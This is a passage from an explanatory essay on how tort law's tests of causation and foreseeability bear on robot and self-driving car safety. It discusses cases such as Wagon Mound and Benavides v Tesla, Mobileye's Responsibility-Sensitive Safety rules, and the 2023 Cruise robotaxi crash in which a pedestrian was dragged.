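Polemis lost its authority after a fire in Sydney Harbour. In 1951, the crew of the Wagon Mound carelessly spilled furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing a ship. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, asked whether the oil was dangerous, and restarted work after being told it was safe. About two days after the spill, molten metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned.

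The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, held that the operators were not liable for the fire. It thought it unjust to hold someone liable for any disaster that followed directly from a slight act of carelessness whose foreseeable effects were trivial. From then on, a defendant was liable only if the kind of damage was foreseeable.

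Foreseeability is fairer than directness but harder to apply. In two cases about the same fire, the courts reached opposite conclusions about whether it was foreseeable. The owners of two ships damaged in the fire also sued, and in 1966 they won by showing that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire. The wharf's owners had little reason to argue this in the first case, because it would have made their own welding look careless.

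Whether an indirect harm counts depends partly on how broadly a court describes it. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. An eight-year-old boy took one, and it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even if an explosion was not.

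A year later, in Doughty v Turner Manufacturing, the Court of Appeal considered a case in which a lid had been knocked into a vat of molten chemicals. After a minute or two, the lid reacted with the liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The worker lost because the court decided that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. He would probably have won if the judges had described both harms as "burns from something hot".

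Robot designers face the same choice when they describe the scald that a limit is meant to prevent.

### The modern American test

American courts usually start by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. If the robot had not left the cup by the laptop, the owner would not have knocked the cup over. This test doesn't work when two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house, so courts make exceptions for such cases. More often, the test counts too many things as causes, including the owner's decision to buy the laptop.

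Once but-for cause is established, courts narrow down which harms count. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American law in works called Restatements. Section 29 of its third Restatement of tort law limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", which here means legally wrongful. The institute would like courts to call this limit "scope of liability" instead of proximate cause, because it is not really about causation.

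In a standard teaching example, a father gives his young daughter a loaded gun, and she drops it on someone's foot. He was careless because she might have fired it. An unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the injury falls outside the risk that made his conduct wrong. The same reasoning applies to a robot that hands a toddler a mug of hot coffee. If the coffee scalds the child, the harm is within the risk. If the mug lands on a sibling's toe without spilling, the harm is probably outside the risk, unless handing a toddler any heavy mug was also careless.

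The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this approach in Thompson v Kaczinski (2009). A couple had taken apart a trampoline and left the pieces in their yard, near a road. Weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver who swerved to avoid it crashed. The court let the case go to trial because a jury could find that harm to motorists was one of the risks of leaving large, light objects unsecured near a road.

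The trampoline would have passed the release rule in SafeManip, a benchmark that allows an object up to five seconds to come to rest, because it had been at rest for weeks. A rule against leaving light objects unsecured outdoors would have covered the trampoline without requiring a weather forecast.

The storm was an intervening act, something a third party or nature does between the defendant's conduct and the harm. An intervening act that relieves the defendant of liability is called a superseding cause. Courts decide whether an act is superseding by asking whether it was among the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. If it was, the defendant usually stays liable, even if a third party behaved badly.

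In McCarthy v Wellington City, a 1966 New Zealand case, the city kept detonators at a quarry without securing them well enough. Boys stole some, and one later exploded and injured another child. The court held that the theft, though deliberate, did not break the chain of causation between the city's carelessness and the injury. One reason to lock up explosives is to keep children from getting them, so a theft by children could hardly excuse the city for failing to secure them.

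The same question helps with the delivery robot that stops on a narrow pavement, forcing a woman with a pushchair into the road, where a car hits her. A court would first ask whether stopping there was careless. If the robot had nowhere else to go, the maker may not be liable at all. If it could easily have pulled into a driveway, the woman's decision to step into the road probably isn't a superseding cause, because people tend to walk in the road when the pavement is blocked. Ordinary carelessness by the driver probably isn't one either, since traffic is what makes the road dangerous. But if a falling roof tile had hit her there instead, the maker would have a good argument that the injury was a coincidence.

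### A driver who looked down for his phone

A Florida jury applied these ideas to a partly automated car in Benavides v. Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

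Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was the sole cause. He admitted that the car was his responsibility, and Tesla said he had pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph setting. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) refused to end the case on that ground. Judge Beth Bloom wrote that an injury can have several proximate causes, as long as each is substantial. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid crashes.

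In August 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

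The plaintiffs said that the car should have had three features it lacked. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) answered each one:

| Missing feature | What the car would have checked | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Its own location | Only one 2019 car had it, and that was a hands-free system |
| Camera-based driver monitoring | Whether the driver was watching the road | Only four cars had it, and checking for hands on the wheel was standard |
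| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | Objects seen by its cameras | No 2019 car could have stopped, and braking for false alarms causes crashes |

Geofencing is close to an action-level constraint, because a car can check its location without predicting anything. But blocking Autopilot would have prevented this crash only by changing what McGee did. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe without Autopilot. Another knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Judge Bloom said the plaintiffs did not have to rule out with certainty the possibility that McGee would have crashed anyway. The jury found Autopilot's design a substantial cause, but its verdict is weak evidence that a geofence would have kept McGee's eyes on the road.

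The driver monitoring is more like a force limit. The car judged McGee's attention by measuring how hard his hands turned the steering wheel. Tesla says he was holding the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. He satisfied the check while looking for his phone, so a stricter hands-on-wheel requirement might have changed nothing. A camera would have measured something closer to the danger.

The plaintiffs' experts also pointed to video in which the car had identified a stop sign about 61 metres ahead, along with a pedestrian and other obstacles. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 48 metres to stop, so it could have stopped before the sign only if it began braking within roughly half a second. Tesla says the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data and could not operate the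 brakes.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending when business groups filed a brief for Tesla on 9 July 2026.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict against Tesla makes manufacturers insurers of reckless customers and will discourage them from adding safety features. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) challenges only the punitive damages, arguing in part that someone else bore most of the fault. If Tesla won only on punitive damages, it would pay less, but the finding that a careless driver and a car's design can both be proximate causes would stand.

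### Harms that a developer did not foresee

McGee made an ordinary human mistake, but a robot run by a large AI model may do something its developers never expected and cannot explain. The developers might then argue that the robot acted on its own, or that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

California has ruled out the first argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot use as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people were at fault. If a household robot in California gave hot coffee to a toddler, its maker could not escape liability by saying that the robot had decided to do it, but could argue that the parents had been told to keep the child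 away.

Abungu proposes a change that would weaken the second argument. In one of his examples, an AI agent that controls a home's appliances starts a fire by turning on the stove while the resident is asleep. The developer could argue that the precise sequence of events was unforeseeable. In many states, a judge who agrees can dismiss a negligence claim at the outset by ruling that the developer owed the victim no duty of care.

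Under Abungu's proposal, courts deciding whether a duty exists would treat any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent as a foreseeable category of harm. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims its developer did not intend. The resident's claim would then go forward without proof that anyone could have predicted that particular fire. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and, under the existing law of proximate cause, whether the harm was too remote.

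His main reason is that developers choose to build systems that are hard to predict. They could use simpler, more transparent software, but they prefer complex neural networks because these perform better. He thinks they should not be able to use that unpredictability as an excuse.

Other scholars draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same unpredictability. According to Abungu, Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that an AI system's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link between a person's mistake and the victim's injury. They say people can't know which precautions would be enough if they can't list the ways a system might fail.

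Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object more generally to removing foreseeability from the duty question. They argue that making people pay for unforeseeable harms is unlikely to make them more careful, because they cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that a broader duty could encourage general precautions.

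Abungu's reply is convincing for the stove. The developer may be unable to predict why the agent would turn it on, but anyone can predict that an unattended burner might start a fire. A rule that blocks the agent from using the stove while everyone is asleep works whatever the agent's reason. Opaque reasoning is a poor excuse when a simple limit on the machine's output would have prevented the harm.

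Abungu's point about choosing simpler software is less convincing for robots. Nobody has shown that a small, transparent program can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, so a developer may have to choose between an unpredictable robot and no robot. This differs from the choice Abungu describes, but it is still a choice, and the law has long held keepers of wild animals strictly liable even though nobody can make a tiger predictable. His proposal is also for negligence cases involving highly autonomous agents, so it would not have governed Benavides, a product liability case about a car that needed a driver.

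### What robot designers can take from the courts

A court examines one chain of events after it has happened. The judges in Thompson v Kaczinski already knew that the trampoline had reached the road. A robot about to put something down has to consider every place the object might end up, even though the object will never reach most of them. The robot also has much less time. More than six years passed between McGee's crash and the verdict, while the barrier-function filter that Wu and colleagues built for care robots has to check a command in less than a millisecond.

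Courts decide who should pay for an injury, and a person can be badly hurt without anyone being liable. Helen Palsgraf lost her case even though falling scales had injured her. A designer who prevented only the injuries that a company would have to pay for would leave people like her unprotected.

Designers can also use the question behind section 29 before an accident, by asking what would make an action careless. The answer often depends on something the robot can measure, such as the temperature of a drink or the distance between a cup and a laptop.

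McCarthy adds that a designer should not disregard a harm just because another person's act is the last step leading to it. The test is whether the precaution is meant to guard against that act. A lock on a robot's medicine drawer exists because a child might open the drawer, so the child's act cannot excuse leaving the drawer unlocked.

What the cases do not provide is a formula that a robot could run. The nearest thing comes from United States v Carroll Towing (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on whether

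B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. If the burden is smaller than the expected loss, leaving out the precaution is careless. The formula concerns whether someone was careless, and it does not settle which of the resulting harms count.

Suppose one in 10,000 handovers of hot coffee near a toddler leads to a burn that costs $200,000 in treatment and suffering. The expected loss is $20 per handover. Putting the mug on a high counter instead takes a few seconds of someone's time, so the robot should do that. Even if the true probability were 20 times lower, the expected loss would be $1, and avoiding it would probably still be worth those few seconds.

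The formula is much less help in deciding whether the robot should carry hot drinks at all. A ban would inconvenience the household every day, and whether it was justified would depend on a probability that nobody has measured. Courts leave such judgements to a jury. Engineers have tried to write them into the software for driving, where traffic rules already settle much of who must give way.

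## Driving rules built on blame: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, argues that no self-driving car can promise zero accidents. Its example is a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, which cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. According to the paper, the car could avoid such situations only by not driving at all. The paper sets the narrower goal that a car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

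Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the duty of care from tort law into limits on distance, speed and braking. It starts from five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on the right of way, should take care where the view is limited, and should avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

Mobileye wanted rules that it could prove safe because test driving provides little evidence of safety. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Showing by mileage alone that a car is a thousand times safer would take around 30 billion miles (48 billion kilometres), and the testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

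### The safe following distance

To avoid hitting the car in front, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max)

- **v** is the speed of the rear car, and **v_f** the speed of the front car.
- **ρ** is the response time, before the rear car starts to brake.
- **a** is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- **b_min** is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve.
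- **b_max** is the hardest braking that it has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, pessimistically assuming that it was speeding up. The third is its braking distance. The last term is subtracted because the front car also travels some distance before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 7.9 metres before braking and 34.0 metres while braking, or 41.9 metres in total. The front car stops in 14.1 metres. The gap must therefore be at least about 28 metres, which the rear car covers in 1.9 seconds at its initial speed.

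The formula resembles the one that keeps factory robots away from people, except that RSS subtracts the front car's braking distance from the required gap. Without that subtraction, the gap would be 42 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that treating every car ahead as stationary would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max, here 8 metres per second squared. If it brakes at 10 instead, it stops in 11.3 metres, and a rear car that does no more than the rule requires hits it at about 4.7 metres per second (17 kilometres per hour). Under RSS, the front car is to blame because it exceeded b_max. The researchers argue that regulators should set values such as b_max, since they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

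### The proper response, and why it works

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. The rear car must then make a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, it may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. It assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards.

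1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, so the drive begins at a safe moment with no collision.
2. From any safe moment, the gap may stay safe for the rest of the drive. In that case there is no collision, because two cars have to come too close before they can touch.
3. Otherwise, the gap at some point shrinks to d. By definition, d leaves enough room to stop even if the front car brakes at b_max, so the proper response avoids a collision.
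4. The response ends with a safe gap or with the rear car at rest, waiting for one. Either way, the next safe moment arrives without a collision, and the argument starts again from step 2.

The car therefore never has to predict the whole journey. Like the barrier function that keeps a cup away from a laptop, RSS guards against future accidents with a condition that software can check now.

A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so cars side by side in their own lanes are in no danger until one drifts. The drifting car must then stop moving sideways. In heavy traffic, the software calculates a limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest. These limits never conflict, partly because RSS does not require a car to speed up. A car that had to accelerate away from a tailgater might have to brake for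 the car ahead at the same time.

The paper extends the rules to junctions, pedestrians and hidden vehicles, and concludes that nobody would collide if everyone complied, a result it calls "utopia". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, describes them as "contracts" between road users and notes that safety is often unachievable when others break them. To help human drivers follow the rules, *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's follow-up, proposes a driver-assistance system that drivers could switch off. It would brake mildly and early to keep them within RSS distances.

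### Crashes that a blameless car could have prevented

A pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car's software may assume she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, so it can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian".

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second when the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and it has no room to swerve. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 21.6 metres to stop and hits her at 5 metres per second. At 14 metres per second, it would have stopped 75 centimetres short of her. A driver who had noticed that the pedestrian was looking at her phone might have slowed to that speed, but RSS does not require the car to do so.

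RSS requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes once a situation is dangerous. If some manoeuvre would avoid the crash without causing another, the car must make it. Read literally, this duty covers only manoeuvres that avoid the collision completely. When none exists, the formal rule requires only braking at b_min or more. At 4 metres per second squared, the car would hit the pedestrian at 11 metres per second, instead of 5 under the hardest braking. Any sensible engineer would make the car brake as hard as possible, but the rule doesn't require it.

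On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority, so a car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from someone standing in the road. The paper allows the software to assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not dart out. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, agree that traffic would come to a standstill if cars treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out. They would instead have the car use context, for example by slowing to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. That would prevent more injuries, but somebody has to estimate how likely a child is to follow the ball, and the estimate can be wrong.

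Early critics thought RSS was designed to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua, who runs Mobileye, called this a misunderstanding in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017) and wrote that human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". An RSS car may break traffic law to avoid a collision, for instance by crossing a solid line. It must not hit a car blocking a junction, even if its own light is green. Shashua invited critics to find a crash in which RSS and common sense disagree about who is to blame. He had found none among 37 types of crash that cover 99.4% of about 6 million crashes in the United States.

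That is a good test of whether RSS assigns blame correctly, but a poor measure of how many people get hurt. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, imagines a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly, or harder than people do, so that human drivers keep running into the back of it. It is never at fault, yet it has twice as many crashes as a human driver. Under both RSS and common sense, the drivers behind would be to blame, so this robotaxi would pass Shashua's test.

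RSS would restrain the robotaxi only a little. The limit b_max caps how hard it may brake when someone is too close behind, but no rule in the paper requires it to have a good reason to brake. A person following one second behind, with a one-second reaction time, has to brake just as hard as the robotaxi to avoid hitting it.

Koopman is writing about crash statistics, not RSS, and RSS is stricter than some of the excuses he describes. In one crash, a robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding car, and one person in each vehicle was injured. The robotaxi company said the other driver was "at most fault". Under RSS, the robotaxi would probably have been to blame as well, because RSS calculates safe distances from the oncoming car's actual speed, whatever the speed limit. Koopman's earlier post *The AV Blame Game* (2022) argues that companies mostly use blame to avoid fixing a safety problem.

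People who want to count only at-fault crashes also have a reasonable point, because a robotaxi company cannot control a drunk driver who hits its parked car. Koopman now favours publishing both figures, since comparing them would show whether robotaxis make roads safer or only shift the blame to human drivers.

### Chains of events and harm without a collision

Shashua gives the example of an aggressive merge that makes the car behind brake and swerve into another lane, where it hits someone. RSS addresses the first step in this sequence by requiring the merging car to leave a safe gap, so the driver behind can brake and has no need to swerve. If that driver panics and swerves anyway, the merging car has still complied with RSS.

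The 2017 paper describes a crash for which its rules do not settle who is to blame. One car follows another at a safe distance on a motorway. The leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower, with a car beside it, cannot get out of the way and crashes. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader would keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead, and the leader broke the rules but did not hit anything. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that there is "no clear responsibility", although a court could still ask whether the leader's driving was a proximate cause.

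A longer gap would prevent it. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, so the gap would have to be 1.5 seconds plus the car's reaction time. The researchers reject this distance because motorway drivers commonly keep much less. But the worked example above already requires a gap of 1.9 seconds for ordinary following, so whether the extra protection is impractical depends heavily on the chosen braking values.

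Simulations give some idea of how well RSS works when other drivers behave badly. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) ran 8,190 cases in which the car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a slower one. A driver model based on RSS failed between 21 and 94 of them, depending on which of three pass marks applied. A model from an earlier UN regulation failed between 195 and 4,623. In 3,620 cases of another car cutting in, the RSS model failed 157 to 329 and the UN model 349 to 2,481. In some of the collisions, the car cutting in hit the automated car from the side. The RSS model did better mainly because it reacted to threats earlier. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often such crashes would happen on real roads.

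RSS also forbids a car from escaping one crash by causing another, even a milder one. Shashua argues that the car cannot judge severity well, since the car it chooses to hit might have a baby in the back seat. He mentions an alternative called "blame transitivity", which would make whoever started the chain responsible for all of it. Mobileye left this rule out but says it could be added if society wanted it. The rule would settle who is responsible for a crash that another driver began, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, but the robotaxi would still have to decide what to do next.

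The rules do not cover harm that occurs without a collision. A passenger can fall and break a wrist when a driverless shuttle brakes hard. A car that stops across the exit of a fire station can block fire engines while keeping a safe distance from everyone, and requiring a longer following distance would not prevent this.

### When the numbers are wrong

A proof about braking distances is reliable only if its braking values are accurate. Koopman and colleagues examined these values in a study that Intel, then Mobileye's owner, funded and helped write. They also found a gap in the formula itself.

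The original proof compares where the two cars come to rest, and it assumes that the front car has the better brakes. The formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. For example, both cars might be travelling at 20 metres per second, with the rear car able to brake at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at only 4. If the rear car doesn't accelerate during its half-second reaction time, it needs 35 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the front car starts slowing while the rear car is still reacting, so the rear car closes in by 1 metre before it slows to the front car's speed. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for such cases.

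Road conditions are a much bigger problem. The study calculated the safe gap for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) under different braking conditions:

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 1 g or more | 727.2 m |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and each gap covers the worst case in its row. The last row describes a rear car on ice behind a front car with excellent grip. This can happen on a single stretch of road, for example if the front car brakes on a cleared tyre track and the rear car has drifted slightly off it. A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave more than 700 metres even on a dry summer day, but without that allowance it could not stop in time on ice.

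In the 2017 paper, the values can already differ for wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues go further and divide driving into many narrow sets of conditions, such as flat dry road or an icy hill, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car then has to recognise which set applies. If it mistakes ice for wet tarmac, it will leave too short a gap even though its calculations are correct. The gap can also be too short because of worn brakes, water on the discs, a run of bad sensor readings, or events that none of the limits account for, such as a boulder that abruptly stops the car in front.

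### RSS and the official standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, took up part of the idea in standard 2846 (IEEE, 2022), which it published in April 2022 and has since amended. For a set of common scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions developers must make about how other road users might behave. It does not require RSS or any other model. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition is more precise than the foreseeability test in negligence law, but developers still need data on how often road users behave in each way.

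A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on finding suitable values. IEEE states that the 2846 standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception and prediction. For example, a car could make every assumption on the list and still mistake ice for wet tarmac.

The United Nations has chosen a test that depends less on blame. Under an earlier UN proposal, automated cars must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) tried to make this measurable by simulating whether a skilled, attentive driver could have avoided each crash. A January 2026 draft requires automated cars to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE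 GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). If a careful driver would have seen the pedestrian at the red light and slowed down, the car that hit her could fail the careful-driver test even though it would not be at fault under RSS.

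RSS remains in use. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios, calls it widely adopted but notes that its distances are intentionally conservative. Mobileye still describes it as foundational to its cars. In January 2026, Mobileye (2026) agreed to buy Mentee Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, for about $900 million. Mobileye said humanoids need more than reactive collision avoidance because they work among movable objects and fragile surroundings, and it presented RSS as part of the foundation for meeting that need.

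The stopping-distance calculations would transfer easily to a robot walking down a corridor, but the shared rules about who gives way are harder to transfer. Drivers have a highway code, a licence and lanes, so a car's designers can reasonably assume that most drivers will follow the rules. A kitchen has no such rules, and a robot's designers could not assume that a toddler reaching for a mug of coffee would follow them.

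## The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is mostly about avoiding collisions and doesn't specify what a car should do after a collision that another driver started. That problem arose in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, when the driver of a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 kilometres per hour) and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for some 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

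Most of the technical evidence comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, whose analysis Cruise (2024) released with many passages blacked out. Cruise paid for the analysis, and Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent's findings against Cruise are therefore more persuasive than those in the company's favour. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines scattered through the released documents and drew harsher conclusions from the same facts. Cruise did not point out the dragging in its first meetings with state and federal regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later.

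### The sequence of events

The robotaxi, with no passengers or safety driver, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with the Nissan beside it on the left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A moment later, the woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

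| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
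| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Smith objects to the shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" because it leaves out the human driver who hit her first. The robotaxi then hit her and dragged her, and these two harms had different causes.

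### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

In a blog post, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. That is true, and the police also found that driver most at fault. But the firm's statement would be just as true if the robotaxi had had ten seconds to brake and had done nothing.

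Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact, so the software would have had no time to decide. If the car could respond only to a person already in its lane, "unavoidably" is close to right.

The robotaxi then took another half second to start braking. Exponent says that braking sooner could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much. Suppose the software had needed 0.2 seconds to decide and the brakes another 0.2 seconds to respond, and the car had then slowed at 7 metres per second squared, roughly the rate that Exponent's braking times imply. It would have hit her at about 10.5 mph, with a third of the energy of the actual impact.

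The car could also have responded to the first collision, which happened in the next lane and in view of its cameras. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before the robotaxi's last chance to brake in time. Almost two seconds before that collision, the robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with one. However, its planner checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and the robotaxi held its speed for about a second before gently accelerating.

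Exponent states in its summary that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, but its figures suggest that a brake request at any point in those 2.1 seconds would have been enough to avoid hitting her. Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people typically take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That is a fair defence of a human driver but a weaker one for a robotaxi, because, as Koopman points out, the industry commonly presents superhuman reaction times as a reason to trust its cars. Cars rarely hit people in the next lane, so braking whenever one does would have little downside.

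Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, before anyone was hurt. It sped up because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman thinks the car may still have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The law also allows "any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe, so whether the car broke it is debatable.

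The safety argument is stronger than the legal one. If the robotaxi had stayed at 5.5 mph until the crosswalk was clear, it would have been roughly 15 metres farther back when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and it could have stopped in about a metre. A rule against speeding up towards an occupied crosswalk is an action-level constraint. To follow it, the car only has to detect that someone is on the crosswalk, not predict what the Nissan will do. The rule would slow traffic at busy crossings, where somebody is nearly always on the crosswalk.

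### Why the robotaxi drove on

The Nissan's driver set both harms in motion, but a lawyer might call the robotaxi's decision to pull over an intervening act. The robotaxi pulled over because it had misidentified where it hit her.

After an impact, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on which side of the car had been struck. It determined this from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software located her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

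The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it made an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road before stopping. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot.

The car's failure to keep recognising her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage because, according to Exponent, the collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. The robotaxi was already treating what it had hit as a possible person, but it drove off because it had the position wrong.

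A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. A rule requiring a minimum distance from people would not have stopped the car either, since the software needs a person's position to calculate the distance.

A check on the wheels ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, and after four seconds the left rear wheel had turned by a noticeably different amount from the others. The software registered a fault and began to stop the car. Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", but it took three seconds, whereas hard braking from 7.7 mph would take about half a second. Without the wheel check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to Koopman.

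### What "minimal risk condition" means

Cruise designed the pullover as a safety measure. Its purpose was to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic.

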